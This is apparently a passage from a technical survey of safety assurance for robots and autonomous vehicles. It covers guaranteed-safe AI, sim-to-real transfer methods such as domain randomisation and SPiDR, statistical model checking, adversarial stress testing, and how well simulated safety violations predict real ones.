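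The reply answers the demand for exactness, but it doesn't show that a suitable over-approximation exists for any particular machine. Someone still has to establish that the set contains the real behaviour, and the racing car example shows that this can fail even in an ordinary corridor. The set must also be narrow enough to permit useful action. If it includes every pedestrian who might step into the road, the verifier will approve a car only if it drives at walking pace or a little faster.

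Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for the model being wrong. If the chance of this is at most ε in each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million and the machine takes ten steps a second. After an hour, or 36,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 96.5%. A car would need a far smaller ε, and unforeseen events make it hard to justify one.

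Their broadest argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because anyone who reads the racing car's sensor model can see that it leaves out reflections. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and Bloomfield and Rushby regard the proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative.

The two sides disagree more about complex machines than about simple ones. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that engineers may be unable to write accurate enough models by hand for AI systems that deal directly with people, economies or ecosystems, and propose that AI could help build those models. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) explains why good predictions alone would not be enough. A learned model may predict that collisions are more common in poor visibility,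 but a safety case has to establish what happens when visibility or a sensor gets worse, and when its own assumptions stop holding.

### Why ARIA moved its applications to cybersecurity

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, created a £59 million programme to demonstrate guaranteed safe AI in practice. ARIA originally planned to apply the approach to cyber-physical systems under the programme, which Dalrymple initially directed. According to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now focuses mainly on cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, but the first-round projects will run to completion.

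ARIA's stated reasons are mainly strategic. It had wanted the cyber-physical projects to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. AI then advanced faster than ARIA had projected, and ARIA now considers the hypothesis falsified. It thinks the need for guaranteed tools is now most urgent in cybersecurity.

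Dalrymple gave a more practical reason in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview about an earlier change to the programme. The programme needed an impact sooner, and feedback loops in information technology are much faster. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

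Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. The thesis also says that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only with verified safeguards has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building verification tools. It still lists robots, aircraft and medical devices as possible later applications.

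These reasons do not include a finding that physical systems are impossible to model. Ammann acknowledges that older proof techniques may not work for neural networks that control physical systems, but that is a difficulty in finding proofs, not in setting bounds on how the physical world behaves. The change is therefore not evidence for or against guaranteed safety for cars or robots, though it removes a round of projects that might have tested the approach on physical systems.

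A firewall's designers can specify exactly which data it may receive and what it should do with them, and they can test a new version within minutes. A robot's designers also need bounds on how much floors, sensors and people can vary, and they have to establish those bounds by measurement.

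## Training in simulation for hardware that differs from it

Engineers can train a robot in a simulator without first finding the bounds that a proof needs. A simulated run needs only one value for each quantity, such as one friction coefficient and one path for a pedestrian. The towel in the earlier example has 2,400 variables, far too many for a method that solves equations on a grid of states, but a simulator only has to update 2,400 numbers at each time step. A learner can still practise on the simulated towel, even though it may not move quite like a real one.

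A learner can also make mistakes in a simulator without risk, and gather experience with less time and hardware. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) cites a project that needed 17 months and 13 robots to collect about 130,000 demonstrations. By contrast, Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of four-legged robots in parallel. Training took under four minutes for walking on flat ground and about twenty for rough ground, and the results transferred to a real robot.

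The drawback is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in the simulator and on the hardware.

### Training across many simulators

The most common remedy is domain randomisation, which trains one policy in many slightly different simulators. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Engineers build a simulator and calibrate it against the real machine.
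2. They choose which parameters to vary, such as mass, friction or lighting, and a range for each.
3. At the start of each episode, the computer draws a random value for every chosen parameter.
4. The learner acts for one episode in that simulator, and over many episodes it adjusts its policy to raise the average reward.
5. The engineers move the finished policy to the hardware, often without further training.

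The policy often has a memory of what it has observed in the episode. If the brakes' gain varies during training, as in the earlier example of a vehicle with unknown brakes, a policy with memory can learn to brake gently, observe how quickly the speed falls, and choose its later braking point accordingly. A policy that receives only the current gap and speed can't adjust its braking to the vehicle in this way.

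Because training maximises an average, the policy may do badly in a small share of the simulators. Suppose each episode draws a maximum deceleration uniformly between 4.8 and 8 m/s², and the policy starts full braking 10 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. It needs more than 5 m/s² to stop in time, so it crashes in about 6% of the simulators. If the real brakes deliver 4.9 m/s², it crashes every time.

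Some methods therefore concentrate on the simulators in which the robot performs worst, or add a simulated adversary that tries to push it off balance. According to He and Xu, this caution is worthwhile when the real conditions are unknown and failure is expensive, but otherwise it needlessly reduces performance.

Randomisation can in principle reduce every kind of mismatch, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, but someone has to choose which parameters to vary. The right choice depends heavily on the task, according to *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026). Some systems adjust the ranges automatically during training, but only for parameters someone has selected, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out. If nobody had thought to simulate missing lidar rays, no number of randomised corridors would have prepared the racing car in the previous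 section for a reflective wall. In a case described by He and Xu, randomising the dynamics was not enough for a four-legged robot, and the engineers first had to correct the simulator's model of its motors.

### When a randomised policy should work on the machine

Chen and colleagues worked out conditions under which domain randomisation succeeds. They measure its loss over an episode of H steps as

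gap = reward of the best policy for the real machine − reward of the trained policy on the real machine.

Each step earns a reward of at most 1, so the gap over H steps cannot exceed H. The analysis assumes that training finds the policy with the best average reward, including policies with memory. It also assumes that one of the simulators matches the real machine exactly, and that any state can be reached from any other in at most D steps on average.

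| Simulators | Extra condition | How the bound on the gap grows with H |
|---|---|---|
| M, all clearly different | some action distinguishes each pair | as a power of log H |
| M, possibly very similar | none | roughly as √H |
| Infinitely many | training often draws simulators close to the real machine, and similar ones give similar rewards | roughly as √H, if their complexity is limited |

For M simulators that may be similar and episodes of H steps, the bound is proportional to D√(M³H log(MH)). If an episode lengthens from 100 steps to 10,000, the available reward grows a hundredfold but the bound grows a little more than tenfold, so the bound on the loss per step shrinks. Chen and colleagues also proved that no policy can avoid a gap of order √H in the worst case.

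The proof begins with a hand-built policy. When the simulators are clearly different, this policy tries actions that tell them apart, discards the simulators that do not fit the results, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. Suppose its gap is at most C in every simulator. The trained policy has at least as high an average reward, so its average gap is also at most C. No gap can be negative, so with M equally likely simulators the gap in any one of them is at most MC, including the one that matches the machine. The hand-built policy resembles model update learning, except that no controller monitor keeps its test actions safe.

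With a continuous parameter such as friction, the chance of drawing the exact real value is zero, so the bound depends on the chance of drawing a simulator close to the real machine. The bound's main term is inversely proportional to that chance. If each parameter has a one in ten chance of being close enough, five independent parameters are all close about once in 100,000 draws. Wider parameter ranges are more likely to include the real machine, but they make simulators close to it rarer in training. The bound is probably very loose, since engineers often randomise many parameters successfully.

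The most troublesome assumption for safety is that the machine can get from any state to any other, because a wrecked car cannot return to the road. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the gap can grow in proportion to H, so the policy may lose a fixed share of the reward however long the episode. Their results also concern total reward, so even a small gap does not rule out a crash.

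Most robots also choose actions from a continuous range, but the known bounds on the sim-to-real gap require a finite set, according to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026). *Learning When to Stop* (2026) does mention a related result for linear systems on how much data domain randomisation needs.

### Penalising disagreement between simulators

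*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) added a safety constraint to domain randomisation. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, for example a cost of 1 whenever one of the robot's joints is too close to its limit. The expected total cost must stay within a budget d. The method multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, so later costs count for less.

Ordinary domain randomisation can keep the average cost across the simulators within the budget, but the cost on the real machine may be higher. As and colleagues proved that

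real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average discrepancy.

The discrepancy is the distance between the next state that a simulator predicts and the one that the machine would reach. L limits how much the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. If γ is 0.99, L is 1 per metre and the simulators are wrong by an average of 1 cm per step, the real cost could exceed the simulated cost by 0.99.

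SPiDR therefore adds a penalty to the cost of every step. In the theoretical version, the penalty is γL/(1 − γ) times the largest discrepancy between the machine and any simulator. With this penalty, the simulated cost is never below the real cost, so a policy that keeps the penalised cost within d in simulation also keeps the real cost within d. The theorem assumes that L and the discrepancies are finite, and that at least one policy can meet the penalised budget.

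Calculating this penalty requires knowing how the real machine behaves, so As and colleagues replace it with a measure of how much the simulators disagree. At each step, they enter the same state and action into several simulators, calculate the variance of the predicted next states, and multiply it by a constant λ. In three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within budget, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

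Suppose three simulated vehicles have brake gains of 1, 0.6 and 0.25. From 10 m/s, full braking for 0.2 s gives speeds of 8.4, 9.04 and 9.6 m/s, with a variance of 0.24. A braking command of 2 m/s² for the same time gives 9.6, 9.76 and 9.9 m/s, with a variance of 0.015. Four periods of gentle braking remove about as much speed as one period of full braking, for a quarter of the total penalty. SPiDR therefore favours braking early and gently. Coasting causes no disagreement between the vehicles, so the ordinary cost of a crash has to deter the policy from coasting into the obstacle.

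Disagreement is an imperfect substitute for the true discrepancy because simulators can share a mistake. If they all assume a dry road, they may agree closely on a stopping distance that is far too short. As and colleagues proved that the variance can bound the discrepancy with high probability, but the bound includes an extra term for how much the machine differs from the average simulator. They assume that this difference is small. They also assume that the predicted next states always vary by some minimum amount, which excludes complete agreement among the simulators.

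As and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, then ran five trials on the real car and ten on the real Go1. On both robots, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the hardware, whereas SPiDR stayed within it. SPiDR also performed the task better on the car, because the other policies often overshot the target. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without falling. RAMU, another method for tolerating errors in the model, followed its commands in only about 12% of trials, but it had been trained without domain randomisation.

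A simulated version of the car task tested whether wider randomisation would have been enough. Policies trained in a simplified model and then drove a simulated car with realistic tyre forces. Ordinary domain randomisation remained unsafe even when the range of throttle strengths grew from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. SPiDR met the budget, although its training simulators also left out the tyre forces. Disagreement among the simulators can therefore sometimes be a sign of an error they all share, but the theory does not guarantee this.

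The budget caps the expected cost, so a policy can meet it and still occasionally violate a limit. To set λ, As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value on the real robot and reducing it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe only if the starting value is large enough, and choosing such a value requires knowing roughly how accurate the simulator is. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to a particular policy on a particular machine, and they propose a separate test before deployment.

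### Adapting after deployment

A policy that must work on a range of machines is often more cautious than any one of them requires. It can perform better if it can estimate which machine it is running on. He and Xu describe rapid motor adaptation, which uses a second neural network for this. In simulation, the policy receives a compact description of conditions such as friction and load, and the second network learns to estimate that description from the robot's recent motion. On the real robot, the policy uses the estimate instead. A four-legged Unitree A1 adapted in this way within a fraction of a second. In another project, a single network used recent observations and actions to control a Digit humanoid as it walked outdoors, without any change to the network's weights.

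The first estimates after deployment may be poor. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) therefore makes the policy more cautious while its estimate is uncertain. Han and Feng tested this in two simulated tasks, moving a robot past hazards and driving a car in a line of traffic. Their method had lower costs and higher rewards than SPiDR. They argue that SPiDR's penalty can become too conservative when the simulators vary widely.

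Adaptation, like model update learning, depends on informative data. When the recent data fit several conditions equally well, the estimate depends on which of them were common in training. Model update learning protects against the other possibilities, but a policy that relies on this one estimate has no such protection unless the engineer adds a shield.

### Rebuilding the simulator from the real world

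Engineers can also make the simulator more like the machine. He and Xu stress that the hardest errors are effects the simulator leaves out, which no choice of parameter values can correct. For the four-legged robot ANYmal, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the simulator's motor equations with a trained neural network. Policies trained in the corrected simulator worked on the real robot immediately and could get it back on its feet after a fall.

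Recordings of the machine can also determine the ranges for domain randomisation. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) analyse a method that fits the distribution of simulator parameters that makes the recorded motion most likely, whereas reachset conformance requires the model to enclose every measurement. They proved that with enough data the fitted distribution concentrates on the true parameters, provided that some setting of the parameters makes the simulator match the machine and the recordings contain enough information to identify them. For example, recordings of gentle braking alone cannot identify the limit of the tyres' grip, so the fitted distribution may favour the wrong value.

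Some systems reconstruct a whole scene. RialTo, which He and Xu describe, scans a real workspace, trains a policy in the virtual copy and transfers it back to the robot. Across eight manipulation tasks, this method improved robustness by more than 67 percentage points over imitating human demonstrations. SplatSim reconstructs the appearance of real scenes to make simulated camera images realistic. Policies trained on its images succeeded in 86.25% of real attempts on average, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

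*Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a robot's known dimensions to work out the scale of its workspace from a video. One AI agent then adjusted the simulated objects and lighting until the simulated views resembled the video, and another wrote and tested a control program in the simulator. All 18 scenes passed the visual check, but the programs completed only 10 of the 18 tasks in simulation. Eight of those 10 also succeeded on the real robot, where a separate mechanism blocked movements outside a safe workspace.

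A scene can look right and still behave incorrectly, because a video may show a bowl's shape and colour but not its mass or friction. Li and colleagues therefore treat the agents' decisions about which objects can move as hypotheses, not measurements.

### A quadrotor among obstacles

*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues, 2026) measured how transfer affected a policy's distance from obstacles. SPiDR limits the total cost of a run, which can hide one brief but serious violation. Tan and colleagues instead limited a smooth approximation of the cost at the worst moment, because entering an obstacle even once may mean a collision. In 10,240 flights in the training simulator, the quadrotor reached its goal every time and entered an obstacle in 0.44% of cases.

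They then compared 100 flights in that simulator with flights in a more detailed one. On average, the deepest incursion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, and the worst was 97.1 mm. When they repeated a tenth of these cases on a real quadrotor, without further training, it entered no obstacles. On a more cluttered hardware course, it flew 11 of 12 legs cleanly but entered an obstacle by 8 cm on the other.

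The task was easier than ordinary flight because the policy received the exact position and size of every obstacle, and external cameras helped to track the aircraft. Tan and colleagues also measured clearance from the quadrotor's centre of mass, so a rotor could overlap an obstacle without counting as an incursion.

They suggest training with enlarged obstacles to allow for the differences between simulators. A 10 cm margin would have covered both the 9.71 cm and the 8 cm incursions. A working aircraft would also need room for its own width, and these tests don't establish an upper limit on future errors.

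### Why walking transfers more readily than manipulation

Legged robots often walk successfully after training only in simulation. *VIRAL* (2025) attributes this to the small number of parameters that matter. If training varies the terrain and the robot's mass over wide ranges and uses a carefully designed reward, the policy usually copes with real ground. Simulators also model leg motors fairly well. Robot hands, by contrast, often have friction, play in their gears, overheating and sensor noise that the simulator leaves out, and they have to handle objects with many different shapes, surfaces and uses.

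The contact itself is harder to simulate because, as He and Xu explain, contact forces change abruptly and depend on tiny surface details that standard robot descriptions do not record. A walking robot can often correct a small error in its contact with the ground on the next step, but a hand that misses its grip by a few millimetres may drop the object or press too hard on the table. *TDC* (2026) describes the mismatch in contact dynamics as the central challenge for tasks of this kind.

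One solution is to make the hardware more tolerant of errors. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation* (Hughes, 2026) reports a policy trained with a rigid simulated gripper and used on a real, flexible one. When the table was 6 mm higher than expected, safety stops fell from 53.3% with a rigid gripper to 16.7% with the flexible one, and successful lifts rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. As with the foam and the metal plate in the previous section, the same position error produces much less force when something yields.

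Humanoid robots have made progress on both kinds of task. *AGILE* (2026) reports that five humanoid skills, including standing up and dancing, transferred to real robots. The main problems during development were inaccurate models of motors and contact, and movements too aggressive for the real motors. *VIRAL* (2025) predicted that simulation alone was unlikely to solve general walking and handling tasks soon. *FetchMan* (2026) has since reported that a humanoid using a policy trained without real data walked to an object and grasped it in 73.3% of attempts in unfamiliar scenes.

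The result covers only one kind of task, fetching objects, and it depended heavily on the policy's design. With a different network for processing camera images, the policy still succeeded 42% of the time in simulation but never completed the full task on the real robot.

Adding real data can help when simulation alone is not enough. *Physical AI* describes a project that combined real demonstrations with simulated ones. The combination raised the average success rate from 45% to 83% across six real-world tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid.

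Success rates like these warrant some caution. He and Xu graded 185 claims about transfer in robot learning, including transfer between tasks and between robots. They found only 15 that both isolated the effect of the transfer and reported how much the results varied, and no independent replication that met their definition.

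## What simulation can show about safety

A policy can complete its task in a simulator without being safe, so engineers also use simulators to test finished policies. They estimate how often a policy fails by simulating random runs that resemble its intended use, and they learn how it fails by searching for the runs most likely to go wrong.

### Counting clean runs

Statistical model checking is the usual way to bound a failure rate. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes it as a series of trials in which each simulated run either satisfies or violates the safety property. The method needs only a program that can produce random runs, and many computers can share the work.

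Suppose a policy fails in a proportion p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is greater than ε, this chance is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. The engineer chooses n so that (1 − ε)ⁿ is no greater than a small number δ, which requires

n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε).

If ε and δ are both 0.01, n is 459. A policy that fails more than 1% of the time has less than a 1% chance of passing 459 runs without a failure. If a policy passes all 459, the engineer can state with 99% confidence that its failure rate is at most 1%. *SMC-ES* (2026) bases a method for training controllers on a guarantee of this form.

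| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

Raising confidence takes far fewer extra simulation runs than showing a lower failure rate. Going from 99% to 99.9% confidence takes one and a half times as many runs, whereas showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

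Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than showing that it is low. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) gives a formula for the number of runs needed to estimate a probability within a chosen margin of error. An estimate within one percentage point of the true probability, with 99% confidence, takes 26,492 runs.

The zero-failure formula no longer applies once a run fails. Legay and Delahaye describe a sequential test that can continue after a failure and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose an engineer wants to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, with about a 1% chance of error either way. The test accepts the lower rate after 453 runs without a failure, and each failure adds about 68 to the clean runs required. If the first seven runs all fail, the test accepts the higher rate.

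When an engineer changes the policy after a failure, the count of successful runs starts again from zero. Repeating this many times weakens the evidence. A policy that fails slightly more than 1% of the time has almost a 1% chance of passing 459 runs by luck. If an engineer tests 50 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 40%.

### What the bound refers to

The bound applies only to the simulator and the distribution from which the engineer drew the runs. Suppose a simulated vehicle travelling at 10 m/s starts to react 10.5 m from an obstacle. Its reaction time is 0.2 s, and each run draws a braking deceleration between 6 and 8 m/s². The vehicle needs at most 10.33 m to stop, so it will pass 4.6 million runs without a crash. If a real road allows only 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 14.5 m and crashes every time.

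Legay and Delahaye warn that the method works only for systems in which every uncertain choice has a probability. The proof of passive safety for ground robots covers any obstacle motion below a top speed. A simulation has to assign a probability to each way an obstacle might move, and the failure rate depends on those probabilities.

The simplest form of the method also covers only runs of a fixed length, whereas the highway proof covers trips of any length. If a car had an independent 1% chance of failing in each ten-second period, it would have a 97% chance of failing at least once in an hour, which contains 360 such periods.

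### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft software has to fail far less often than once in a hundred runs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing cannot establish such low rates. In their example, a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average. Testing one copy until it failed would be expected to take over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years to produce a failure, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

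Engineers could also try to extrapolate from the improvement they see as they remove bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure formula to cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. If deaths did occur at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough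 for a comparison. A larger fleet can cover these distances sooner, but other road users bear the risk during the testing.

Simulators can greatly reduce the time that testing takes. To have 99% confidence that a system meets Butler and Finelli's target, an engineer needs about 4.6 billion flights without a failure, or 46 billion hours. A computing cluster that simulated 100,000 aircraft at 100 times real speed would finish in a little over six months. But the result would support the same claim about a real aircraft only if the simulator included everything that causes a failure as often as once in a billion flights, and more runs of the same simulator cannot show that it does.

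### Searching for failures

Random runs are an inefficient way to find rare failures, so engineers can search for them using falsification. The engineer scores each run, for example by the smallest gap between two vehicles, and an optimisation program adjusts the traffic, weather or sensor errors to reduce the score. If the gap reaches zero, the program has found a crash.

A crash found this way may depend on a coincidence too unlikely to matter. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely failures. The method uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the disturbances, as *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains. In an early application, Lee and colleagues used it to find the most likely flight paths to a mid-air collision between aircraft using a prototype collision avoidance system.

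*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversary to search for failures in the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the adversary adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The adversary loses more reward for unlikely errors than for likely ones. If the run ends without a collision, it also receives a penalty that grows with the closest distance between the vehicles.

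In 2,000 random runs, the truck never collided. After 1,000 training runs, the adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs. Warner and colleagues also tried a generative model, which they trained repeatedly on the most dangerous errors found so far. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs and used about 20 times as much computation per collision. But its collisions were more varied than the adversary's, which tended to follow a single pattern, and they required errors that were much more likely to occur. In five of the nine collisions, the truck could still have braked in time, so Warner and colleagues attributed those five to the planner.

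The adversary chose the sensor errors to cause collisions, so the 94.6% does not estimate the truck's failure rate. The 2,000 random runs bound that rate at about 0.23% with 99% confidence, but only for this manoeuvre and the assumed sensor errors. Warner and colleagues set the size of those errors as an upper limit for an acceptable sensor, without measuring a real one.

### Estimating the probability of rare events

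Importance sampling combines a search for dangerous conditions with an estimate of how often they lead to failure. The engineer simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, then corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

weight = probability of the conditions in reality / probability of the conditions in the simulation.

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of runs.

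Suppose a vehicle meets ice on one approach in 10,000. It crashes on 20% of the icy approaches and never on the others, so the true crash rate is one in 50,000. In 1,000 random runs, the vehicle would probably never meet ice. The engineer instead puts ice in half of the runs, and 100 of those 500 runs end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is

100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002,

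which is one in 50,000. Its standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary random sampling would need about 5.6 million runs for the same precision. Even for an event as common as one in a thousand, *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that a relative error of 1% takes 10 million ordinary samples.

The speed-up in the ice example is so large because the engineer already knew what caused the crashes. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested an entire driving system, including its learned perception, on a simulated highway. The paper's method had to learn from earlier runs which traffic conditions were dangerous, and it was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random sampling.

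The method still relies on the engineer's probabilities. If ice is really present on one approach in 1,000, the crash rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the error.

A failure outside the conditions the engineer concentrated on can also distort the estimate. If one of the 500 runs without ice ended in a crash, its weight would be about 2, and the estimate would rise from 0.00002 to about 0.002. When engineers can run only a few tests, the estimate can therefore be far from the true value. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) gives this as a reason to choose a small set of tests by how well they cover the possible scenarios.

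### When a search finds nothing

If a falsification program finds no failure, the engineer cannot use the zero-failure formula, because the runs did not come from the distribution of normal use. The program may have searched the wrong region or stopped too early. The result is useful only if the engineer can argue that the tests covered the possibilities.

That argument is easy when the physics is simple. For the braking vehicle, one safe run at the weakest deceleration shows that all the stronger ones are safe too. This is a small proof, and the simulation is one of its steps. Without a known relation between tested and untested scenarios, coverage soon becomes impossible. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 numbers to describe each scenario for a robot that grasps and lifts objects. Ten values for each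 number would make 10¹⁹ combinations.

Random simulation runs can miss many unsafe situations even when none of the runs ends in a crash. Prebet and colleagues' retrained highway network completed 1,000 random runs without crashing, which supports a failure rate below about 0.5% with 99% confidence, yet the verifier found thousands of unsafe regions. Both results can be true because random traffic may seldom enter those regions.

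Parashar and colleagues point out that searches in simulation can also find failures that appear only because the simulator simplifies the physics, and can miss scenarios that would cause severe failures on the real system. They use a limited number of tests on the real system to correct the simulator's predictions, and spread those tests across different kinds of scenario because many examples of the same failure add little.

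### A statistically verified cartpole and quadrotor

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) made statistical model checking part of training and then ran the policies on hardware. They used a cartpole, which is a cart that moves along a rail to balance a pole, and a quadrotor that had to reach a series of target positions. The safety properties set limits on position, speed and angle.

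Their method gradually enlarges the region of starting states in which a policy is safe:

1. A simple linear model of the machine supplies a small starting region and a controller that provably stays safe in it, as long as the linear model is accurate.
2. The computer trains a neural network on simulated runs from that region.
3. It tests the network on new random runs, with ε and δ both set to 1%.
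4. If any run violates a limit or falls short of the required performance, the computer adds it to the training set, retrains the network and starts a new test.
5. If the network passes, the computer enlarges the region in one direction and repeats the process. It stops when it can no longer enlarge the region in any direction.

The final regions were 6.14 times larger than the starting regions for the cartpole and 224 times larger for the quadrotor. This difference is mostly due to the number of variables, which is four for the cartpole and twelve for the quadrotor. Both regions grew by about 57% per dimension on average.

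Curcio and colleagues compared their networks with four policies trained by more common reinforcement learning methods, with domain randomisation. All four earned similar total rewards by the end of training, but none passed the test. In the enlarged regions, they violated a limit in 7% to 20% of cartpole runs and 15% to 54% of quadrotor runs, even though their average rewards were good. But the comparison was unequal, because the new method trained for hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, while each of the others used one.

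On the hardware, Curcio and colleagues tested two versions of their policy against the linear controller, with and without a powerful fan blowing on the machines. The version they had trained with noisy sensors and motors did best. It steadied the cartpole in less than two seconds from every starting position, with or without the fan, while the linear controller usually took most of the 20-second run. It also followed the quadrotor's course most accurately. The linear controller failed on that course when the fan was on.

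These results show that the policies can work on real machines but don't test the 1% bound. Curcio and colleagues report tracking errors and settling times for a small number of real runs. Checking the bound directly would take 459 clean runs on each machine, with starting states and disturbances drawn as they were in the simulator.

Some policies passed the statistical test but later failed. After the first round of training, the policy trained without noise could not stabilise the cartpole. Neither first-round quadrotor policy could complete its course in a second, more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer and propose its size as a measure of readiness for deployment. This is plausible, but the final policies had also trained for longer and on harder cases, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the larger region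 from that of the extra training.

### Comparing simulated and real violations

Directly testing whether simulation results are good evidence of safety requires many real runs under conditions that match the simulation, with safety scored separately from task success. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of research on robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) caution against treating task success as direct evidence of safety and find a shortage of safety benchmarks for manipulation.

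In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a benchmark from 200 simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Each task has a goal and a separate safety rule, such as closing a jar before lifting it or not toppling any object. A monitor checks the rule at every step. The policies are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

In more than 23,000 simulated runs, success and safety often did not occur together. After training on safe demonstrations of the tasks, the policies still broke the rule in 6% to 21% of their successful runs. Without that training, policies appeared safe in about 80% of runs, but mostly because they never touched the objects. When they did touch one, they broke the rule 30% to 54% of the time.

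Peng and colleagues then compared the three strongest policies in simulation and on a real robot arm. In the clutter task, the arm had to retrieve an object from among tableware without dropping or knocking anything over. In a shortened cabinet task, it had to open a drawer after clearing the drawer's path. Each policy did both tasks in the familiar scene and in changed scenes, where the target looked different or the objects had moved. This gave 12 conditions, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs in each. A safe success is a run that achieves the goal without breaking the rule.

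| Task and scene | Policy | Safe successes, simulated | Safe successes, real | Violations, simulated | Violations, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, familiar | π0.5 | 24 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| | π0 | 23 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, changed | π0.5 | 18 | 13 | 0 | 17 |
| | π0 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Cabinet, familiar | π0.5 | 12 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
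| | π0 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 21 |
| Cabinet, changed | π0.5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| | π0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

Across the 12 conditions, the linear correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for violations.

In the changed clutter scenes, the policies completed 90 simulated runs without a violation. By the zero-failure formula, that supports a violation rate below 5% with 99% confidence. On the real robot, they broke the rule in 53 of 90 runs (59%), a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

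The simulator had seemed accurate in the familiar clutter scene, with no violations in 90 runs compared with four on the real robot. Checking it only in that scene would have given an engineer little warning of what happened when the scene changed.

The simulator predicted too few violations in seven conditions and too many in three, so no single multiplier would have corrected all its predictions. Multiplying also cannot correct a prediction of zero.

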